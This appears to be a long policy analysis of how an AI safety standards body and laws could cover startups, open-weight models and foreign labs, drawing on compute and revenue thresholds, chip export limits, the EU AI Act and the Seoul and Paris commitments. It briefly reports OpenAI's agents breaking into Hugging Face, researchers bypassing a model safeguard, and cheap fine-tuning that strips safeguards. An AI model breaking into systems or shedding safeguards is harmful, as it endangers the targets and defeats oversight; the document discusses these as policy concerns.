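TechCentral reports that Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body would exempt startups and academic systems but cover every frontier-class model by American and foreign developers. These rules conflict if a startup builds a frontier-class model. Whether the startup is exempt then depends on whether the body applies its criteria to the company or the model. American state legislation does some of each.

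Under California's SB 53, signed in 2025, a developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold and provides for independent audits from 2028.

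| Test | Example | Who could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations in California | A firm that copies a stronger model or trains more efficiently |
| Revenue | More than $500 million in all three states | A well-funded lab with nothing on sale |
| Capability | Hassabis's "frontier-class" models | A firm whose model nobody has tested |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects firms that could not afford to comply. As a hypothetical example, an independent audit might cost $5 million regardless of the developer's size.

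| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $10 million | 50% |

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the audit costs 1 per cent of revenue, which a growing company can probably afford. But revenue is a poor measure of what a lab can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues, was reportedly worth $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. Such a lab could afford the audit many times over and still fall below the revenue threshold.

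### Dangerous models below the thresholds

A compute threshold would cover such a lab if it trained a very large model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth of that, well below California's threshold.

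The Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that a strong model could fall far below California's computing threshold. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so a startup could not have built V3 from scratch for that amount.

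Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers, is cheaper still. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a published Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The experiment shows that a small team can add a valuable skill to an existing model without coming near a compute or revenue threshold. It does not show that anyone can build a strong model for a few dollars, because Alibaba had already paid for most of the underlying ability.

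New York's original bill tried to deal with this by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. That would have covered a serious commercial effort but not an experiment the size of s1. Fine-tuning a published model can also remove its safeguards at little cost, and SB 53 counts only the computing power that a developer itself uses.

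Cheaper training mostly lets small firms reach a level that the largest labs passed some time ago, because those labs also benefit from better methods and can spend far more on their next models. This lag is reassuring if the danger comes from having a more capable model than everyone else. It is much less reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide somebody through making a biological weapon, because small firms will eventually reach that level.

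### Whether to exempt small firms

Most AI startups build products on models that larger developers run for them, rather than training powerful models themselves. Auditing these startups in the same way as the larger developers would mostly repeat work on the underlying model. A fixed cost could also drive out small competitors, which would support Cohere's complaint about SAFA.

The argument for including small firms is that the harm to victims is the same whatever the developer's revenue. Also, if a large lab has to test a model for months and a startup is exempt, researchers and investors who dislike the delay can move to the startup. California's rule on affiliates stops a large company from hiding its revenue in a subsidiary, but it does not stop employees from leaving to found an independent firm.

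Each argument is right about some firms. Exempting every startup would be a mistake, but so would requiring a full audit of each one. In a hypothetical example, 100 startups each need a $5 million audit every year, for a total of $500 million. One of them has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion accident that year, an expected loss of $100 million. Even if the audits removed the whole risk, they would cost five times as much as they saved.

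Now suppose the body gives each model a short screening test for $50,000 and audits only those that show dangerous abilities. Screening costs $5 million in total. If the test has an 80 per cent chance of finding the dangerous model, it prevents $80 million of expected damage. Even if it also wrongly flags five harmless models, the six audits cost $30 million, bringing the total to $35 million.

This is the case for a capability trigger. SAFA's planned benchmarks could serve as one, but only if someone runs them, and a firm that suspects it will fail has a reason not to. Firms above a low compute threshold could be required to run the benchmarks as a screening test, and the result, rather than the firm's size, would determine whether a full audit followed. Firms that fine-tune other people's models might still fall below that threshold.

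### Lower fees, shared tests and a vote

Graduated fees would solve part of the cost problem. If members paid 0.1 per cent of revenue, a developer earning $10 billion would pay $10 million and one earning $10 million would pay $10,000. If ten small developers each needed a $5 million audit, the large members would have to cover almost all of the $50 million. They might accept this because an accident at a small firm could lead to harsh laws for everyone, but they would also be subsidizing possible competitors. Lower fees also would not reduce the work inside the startup, where a few engineers may have to spend weeks answering auditors' questions.

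A shared testing facility could reduce that work. Few startups employ specialists in biological weapons or have secure systems for testing a model's ability to attack computers, and it would be wasteful for each to acquire its own. The facility would need staff who did not work for rival labs and strict limits on what they could reveal, much as INPO needs confidentiality agreements before reactor startups will talk to it. Hassabis expects testing to bring some status, and called the "frontier" label a "prestige kind of asset". If he is right, some startups would volunteer for tests to impress customers and investors.

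Small firms are also more likely to trust rules they help write. FINRA reserves three of the ten industry seats on its board for firms with no more than 150 registered representatives. This gives small firms a voice without letting them block a rule, because public governors hold the majority. INPO gives newcomers less influence. They can advise it through a committee, but its board is made up of utility chief executives. According to TechCentral, Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Reserving some industry seats for startups would fit that design.

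These measures could become stages of membership. A startup might begin by reporting incidents and taking the screening test, then owe full audits once a model showed dangerous abilities. INPO has roughly similar stages, and TerraPower moved from the supplier programme to full membership. But a startup could stay at the first stage indefinitely if moving up required its consent. Reactor companies will eventually need a commercial licence, which gives the NRC a chance to insist on more. An AI startup needs no licence, so a state or federal law would have to require the full audit once its model failed the screening test.

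## Developers who publish their model weights

A law could stop a startup from selling a model that failed a screening test. It could do much less if the startup had already published the weights, because everyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

### What a recall can reach

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls after Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed that the flaw was severe but disabled both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later. It could comply because customers used the models through services it could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could still have shut down its own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

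The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open and closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, control access or withdraw the model. Users can also remove many of the safeguards trained into the model, and the safeguards in recent open models hardly hindered AISI's testers.

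FINRA can punish a broker by expelling it because the broker needs to keep trading, and NEIL can threaten to drop a reactor because the operator needs to stay insured. Someone running their own copy of a model needs nothing more from its developer and has no account the developer can close. Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence with an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon can enforce that policy only against people it can find.

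Suppose criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after two months, the total is $20 million, but if the weights are public and the criminals keep using them for three years, it is $360 million. Fining the developer after two months would prevent none of the remaining $340 million. It could only make this developer, or another one, more careful about its next release.

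Many companies that publish model weights have sales to lose, unlike the publisher in the opening section's table. Amazon, for example, also sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, Bedrock. A government could threaten that income, but it would have to do so before the weights were released.

### The open models of late 2026

Chinese labs led the field for most of 2026. In September Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were close together at the top. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that in early November Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral published those of Mistral Large 4.

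American companies have returned to open models too. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, and Nvidia and the startup Reflection followed in October with models for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Amazon's Ergo came out two months later.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, as measured by an index that combines many capability tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag for the length of task that a model can complete.

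The newest figures come from researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts back from the day each model's weights became public to the first closed model on public sale with an equal or higher score. The table also includes cybersecurity results from AISI and from a list of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
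|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
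| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Ergo | 175 days at release |

Some of the differences come from when the lag was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release because no better open model appeared. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on DeepSWE, a coding test, but lost by 35.7 to 67.9 on a test of scientific work. Amazon also wrote its own coding test from tasks it kept out of its training data. Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on it, compared with 65.4 for Amazon's Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi. Open models may be further behind on unfamiliar work than some popular tests suggest, although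 Amazon had an obvious interest in a test on which its own model beat every open rival.

AISI's cyber estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Its earlier tests, on open models released during most of 2025, found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 uses a different index, so it does not prove that the gap has widened again.

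CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The closed models had just improved sharply, with AISI seeing some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim to know whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

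### How much of a lead survives a safety review

Suppose SAFA's members can put a new capability on the market 120 days before the best open developer publishes it. If the members agree to wait 30 days for a review and the open developer keeps to its schedule, the members' lead falls to 90 days.

The same subtraction gives very different results for other leads. The table uses Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, the four-month average, and the six-and-a-half-month lead for cyber capability.

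| Lead without a review | 10-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 54 days | 34 days | None (26 days behind) |
| 120 days | 110 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 195 days | 185 days | 165 days | 105 days |

These figures assume that a review delays a model's release but not the start of work on the next one. If each 30-day wait also delayed the next model, and the open developer never slowed down, a 120-day lead would be gone after four generations.

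They also assume that the open developer learns nothing from the members' products. Some open developers may use distillation to copy closed models, so delaying those models would delay their copies too. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Zhipu's plans as saying that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A developer that depends heavily on members' outputs would be delayed by most of the 30 days, so the members would keep most of their original lead.

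The lead that closed models have over open-weight ones gives the public time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. A review doesn't have to shorten this window if the lab lets trusted defenders use the model during the tests. The review would delay the public release by a month, but hospitals and software companies could start their repairs on the first day.

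At these rates, a safety body could not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long even if every member followed its rules. Members could refuse to release a model with that capability, but an open developer could publish an equivalent within months. Delaying it further would require power over that developer or the businesses it relies on.

### Five places to attach an obligation

| Point of control | Who would be bound | Who would escape |
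|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Companies with staff, assets or sales in the country | Foreign labs with none of these, and people who modify published models |
| Supplier of computing power | Labs that need rented or imported chips for large training runs | Labs with enough chips of their own, and anyone who only fine-tunes |
| Hosting site | Anyone who wants to publish on that site | Developers who publish elsewhere, and holders of existing copies |
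| Cloud service | Customers who rent machines to run large models | Owners of suitable hardware, and users of small models |
| Business that deploys the model | Banks, hospitals and other firms under regulation | Criminals and private users |

The developer is the best place to start because, until the weights are published, nobody else has a copy. Some developers already launch a model before they publish its weights, which leaves time for a review. According to AISI, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow at the end of the month. A developer could sell access to the model during the review.

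Few open developers seem likely to submit to an industry safety body unprompted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F, with Mistral last, and Zhipu and Alibaba each got a D−. The institute told all four to publish a full safety framework. xAI, whose main models were closed, also failed, so carelessness is not limited to open developers. But a closed lab that improves its safeguards next year can apply them to a model it is still running, while an open developer cannot impose them on copies that others have already downloaded.

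The planned American bodies treat open models inconsistently. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover frontier models whether "open or closed" (TechCentral), but SAFA's first round is expected to leave out many open developers. A voluntary White House scheme to review the cyber risks of some closed models reportedly did not cover open ones either (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

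### Chips and the limits of a compute rule

Governments can slow some open developers by restricting their access to computing power. Since 19 November 2026, American chip suppliers have needed permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Some overseas data centres that already serve such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so.

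Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could be delayed until about mid-2027, and that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model.

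Developers with other sources of chips are harder to slow. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical to determining whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs near the level of the leading Western labs.

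As a rough estimate, a developer below the limit with 330 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could perform about 2.9 × 10²² operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would take the 330 chips about 200 days. The limit would therefore slow a lab training a model of that size and make training a much larger one impractical. It would not hinder someone fine-tuning a published model, since the s1 experiment needed only 16 chips.

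Another weakness of the American rule as a safety measure is that a Chinese lab cannot escape it by testing its models more carefully. The Commerce Department will consider permit requests case by case, so it could change this by attaching safety conditions to the permits. At present the rule may give the leading closed labs and their customers more time, but it gives the restricted labs no reason to behave differently with the chips they have.

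### Hosting sites and clouds

Many people download open models from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. A large host could require a test report before listing any model above a certain level of capability. This requirement would cover foreign developers and people who upload modified versions, even if they had no dealings with the host's government. It would have to apply before the first download, because taking down a model's page would not delete the copies people had already made.

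Cost would be a problem. Suppose people uploaded five modified versions a day of models powerful enough to need checking. At $50,000 each, the price of the hypothetical screening test in the last section, checking them would cost about $91 million a year. An automated test at $500 would bring this below $1 million but might miss more. A hobbyist could not afford either test for every version, so the host or the original developer would probably have to pay.

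Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest. It publishes its own open models and sells the chips that people use to run other developers' models, so it gains from a large supply of free models. A rival might suspect it of using safety tests to delay competing releases. Independent testers and a right of appeal would reduce that suspicion. But a developer that disliked the rules could still publish on its own website or on a host in another country.

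Cloud providers have more control over very large models, because few people own machines that can run them. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte of memory, a user needs about 1,100 gigabytes, or 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most small users would have to rent the chips, and a cloud provider could ask who they were and refuse to run an untested model.

This control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. Privacy protections also limit what a cloud provider can see. Amazon says that Bedrock does not store Ergo customers' prompts or outputs and that Amazon's operators have no access to the system. Businesses have good reasons to want these protections, but they leave Amazon with little ability to check conversations for misuse. Amazon could still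 check each customer's identity and the model that customer supplies.

### Businesses that use open models

Businesses that use open models can be identified and located, and they are often regulated. A financial regulator could require banks to use only tested models, and the banks would then ask developers for the test results. Under such a rule, Moonshot could still publish its weights, but it would have trouble winning American banks as customers if it refused the tests.

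The prospect of new rules already seems to influence customers. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said customers were concerned that new American rules might block Chinese models or make businesses disclose that they use them, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Amazon benefits from this worry because it sells a domestic alternative. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) found no general ban as of October, but described limits on government purchasing, defences against distillation and support for American open models.

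Rules for deployers would prevent some accidents at well-meaning companies. A hospital, for example, might learn from a test report that a model gives unsafe advice or leaks records, and choose another model. Criminals would not ask for such reports, so to reduce deliberate misuse, a government has to act on the developer or on whoever supplies criminals with chips, downloads or rented machines.

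### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines several of these points of control. Its basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market. The provider must prepare technical documents for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

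Open providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or places extra limits on users above a certain size. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, as ABC Money notes, so it probably does not qualify.

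The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute because of their capabilities. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the provider publishes the weights.

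Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The following cases are invented.

| Case | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| A lab releases a 5 × 10²⁴-operation model under a free licence | Only the copyright and training-data duties |
| The lab makes large users of that model buy a licence | All the ordinary duties |
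| A lab releases a 3 × 10²⁵-operation model under a free licence | All the ordinary duties, plus those for systemic risk |
| A startup fine-tunes the 3 × 10²⁵ model with 10²¹ operations | The startup does not become the model's provider |
| A company retrains the 3 × 10²⁵ model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | The company becomes a provider, with the duties for systemic risk |

The startup in the table uses a ten-thousandth of the computing power that would make it a provider. That threshold exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. But removing safeguards takes little computing power, so the threshold also exempts some of the most dangerous modifications. A rule based on what the modified model can do would cover more of them.

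The 10²⁵ threshold has a similar flaw. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5 is less than a tenth of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵. Yet the two models scored 148.2 and 150.0 on Epoch's capability index, well within the margin of error. The Act would presume systemic risk in GPT-5 but not in an open model of about the same ability, unless the Commission intervened. Larger open models may still exceed the threshold. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so by the rule applied earlier to DeepSeek's V3, it would reach the threshold after training on about 30 trillion pieces of text.

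Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amazon's revenue has recently been about $200 billion a quarter, so its maximum fine would be roughly $24 billion. With an L that large, Amazon has a strong reason to test a model before publishing it. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for published weights this would do no more than the American order did in the example of Fable 5.

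Under the guidelines, a European company that builds a model into a product counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's market. The company then takes on duties it may be unable to meet because it did not train the model, which gives it a reason to choose a model whose developer accepts the EU's rules.

### The case for open weights

The June shutdown is a good argument for open models. Anthropic's customers around the world lost two products overnight because of an American order they had no say in. A company that runs an open model on its own servers does not face that risk. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task.

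Some users would have no adequate model if developers did not publish their weights. Mozilla's report describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. These projects pose so little danger that any sensible threshold would exempt them.

Outside researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. Publishing weights lets anyone check a developer's claims, whereas a developer that keeps them private can choose its critics and stop cooperating with them. Open releases are often incomplete, though, and when Mozilla examined 16 notable ones, it found that none supplied the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A government could also obtain private weights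 for selected researchers. This would preserve some scrutiny without giving everyone copies, but researchers would depend on the government to choose them.

Open models also hold down prices. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. This competition lends some support to Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. Lower prices also help attackers, but the same is true of almost any useful technology.

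Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers. There is some evidence for this view. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Both men's companies depend on open models, but a hospital or small business that cannot afford the best closed model would still gain from a good free one.

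Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. Software companies can respond by delivering updates faster, but they cannot make every customer install them.

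Publishing a model's weights is much riskier when the model introduces a new attacking ability than when defenders have already had time to use the same ability. Suppose a hospital needs 90 days to protect itself after a closed model with a new attacking ability appears, and criminals need 7 days to start using an open equivalent. If both models are released on the same day, the hospital is exposed for 83 days. If the open model comes out 64 days after the closed one, the hospital is exposed for 19 days. If it comes out 120 days after, the hospital is protected before the criminals can start.

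Another objection is that a rule on American developers would achieve little. If the United States had made Amazon hold back Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for almost a month and scored higher on Raschka's index. The restriction would have moved users to a Chinese model, another form of leakage, without making the world's open models any less capable.

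This is a convincing argument for leaving alone a model that is no more dangerous than those already public, but it does not apply to a model that would be the first to make a new dangerous ability available to everyone. A body could run a short test comparing each proposed release with the best existing open models, and require a full review only if the new model was clearly more dangerous. Ergo might have passed the short test in days. Because open models usually trail closed ones by months, the testers would often know from the closed models which abilities to look for.

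## AI labs in other countries

Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot not to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone else who wants to influence a lab like Moonshot has to threaten something it values, persuade it to make a promise or work through its government.

### Europe's conditions

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, offering a model as a free download from a public site counts as putting it on the market, so a developer can fall under the Act without selling anything in Europe.

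A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks the developer's technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the developer appears to be breaking the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The representative is not liable for the developer's fines. Developers of open models are exempt from appointing a representative unless their models pose systemic risk.

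The Act describes developers' duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details them in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. They agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally bring in independent evaluators. They also agree to report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

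| Position in August 2025 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not among the signatories | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu |

Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI thought the other two chapters would harm innovation. Both companies must still obey the Act. A developer that does not sign the Code lacks a recognised way to show that it complies, so it must show this some other way and can expect more questions. Meta's refusal to sign therefore matters much less than its absence from SAFA, which has no law behind it.

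Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require changes and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's original V3 therefore has several months left, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, had no grace period.

Companies with worldwide revenue below €500 million face a fixed maximum fine of €15 million, so a Chinese startup with revenue of €100 million could owe 15 per cent of its revenue. But the Commission would struggle to collect the money from a company with no European assets.

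An Italian privacy case shows the difficulty. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal information. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

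### Conditions on the American market

Hassabis wanted his rules to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The obvious method is to bar untested models from the American market. If a lab gives its weights away, a ban might protect some Americans without putting much pressure on the lab.

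Suppose Americans spend $100 million a year using a Chinese lab's open model. They pay $30 million to the lab for its service and $70 million to American cloud companies that run downloaded copies. If the United States bars the lab's service, the lab loses $30 million a year, but its customers can all move to the cloud companies and Americans can use the untested model as much as before.

The government could also ban the cloud companies from running the model. That would end most of the model's commercial use in the United States, but it would not increase the lab's loss, because the lab never received any of the $70 million. A government that wants to protect its own hospitals and banks should therefore put the condition on the companies that host and deploy models. To change how the lab works, the government has to find something the lab values more than its American sales.

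Existing American restrictions were not designed to do this. Besides the federal limits on purchasing, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to those listed. The department cited Zhipu's contribution to China's military modernisation, so passing a safety test would not get the company off the list.

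The new limits on remote access to American chips could hurt Chinese labs far more than losing sales would. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the limits, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the U.S. Commerce Department offered access in return for safety tests, labs that rent chips abroad would have a strong reason to accept. But Beijing might forbid them to, as it forbade audit firms to accept U.S. inspections before Congress threatened to delist Chinese companies.

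Several countries could also combine their markets by accepting the same test. The foreign lab in the opening section's table had $10 million at stake in one country. It stayed out because joining would have cost $20 million, more than its expected loss from staying out ($9 million) plus its private gain from joining ($5 million). If two such countries each required their own test at that cost, the lab would refuse both. If they accepted one test between them, the lab would have $20 million at stake and an expected loss of $18 million, so it would join (18 + 5 > 20).

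Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, cites the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force as international bodies that worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The task force sets standards against money laundering, and when it lists a country as deficient, banks elsewhere become more cautious about business with that country. The country's whole economy suffers, so its government has a reason to fix the problem. AI has no comparable network of companies that already check where their customers come from, and few countries would want to restrict business with China to enforce a safety standard.

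### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

It is easier to get labs in other countries to sign a safety commitment than to penalize them for breaking it. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. Two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later, as did Nvidia and the American startup Magic.

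Each company promised that, before a summit in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The deadline made the promise easy to check. By March 2025, METR had found published policies from 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories, but none from the three Chinese signatories. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute judged that Zhipu still lacked a full framework, but so did Mistral, another Seoul signatory. A published policy is weak evidence of compliance, since a company can describe a limit and then ignore it.

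In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Parmy Olson argued that the Paris summit should have turned existing voluntary promises into requirements. The governments instead produced a broad declaration about accessible and trustworthy AI. China and 60 other countries signed it, according to TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025), while the United States and Britain refused. China gave up little by signing, because the declaration did little to constrain its labs.

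President Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with a meeting of about 50 people, many attending by video. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, a much more specific text. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups as its first signatories.

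| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Chinese companies | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | None |
| Google and Meta | Both signed | Neither signed |
| Governments that signed | None (a companies' pledge) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
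| Main promise | Set limits on risk and stop if a model exceeds them | Allow independent tests, share warnings and be able to interrupt models |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to give qualified outside experts access and to disclose known risks. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports.

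A common format would be useful because one lab's claim that a model is safe may now rest on completely different tests from another's. But the call creates no authority that could order a company to stop a model, and it contains no sanctions, according to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*. It also sets no deadline for signatories to submit their first results. In early December the call was less than a month old, which was too soon to judge compliance.

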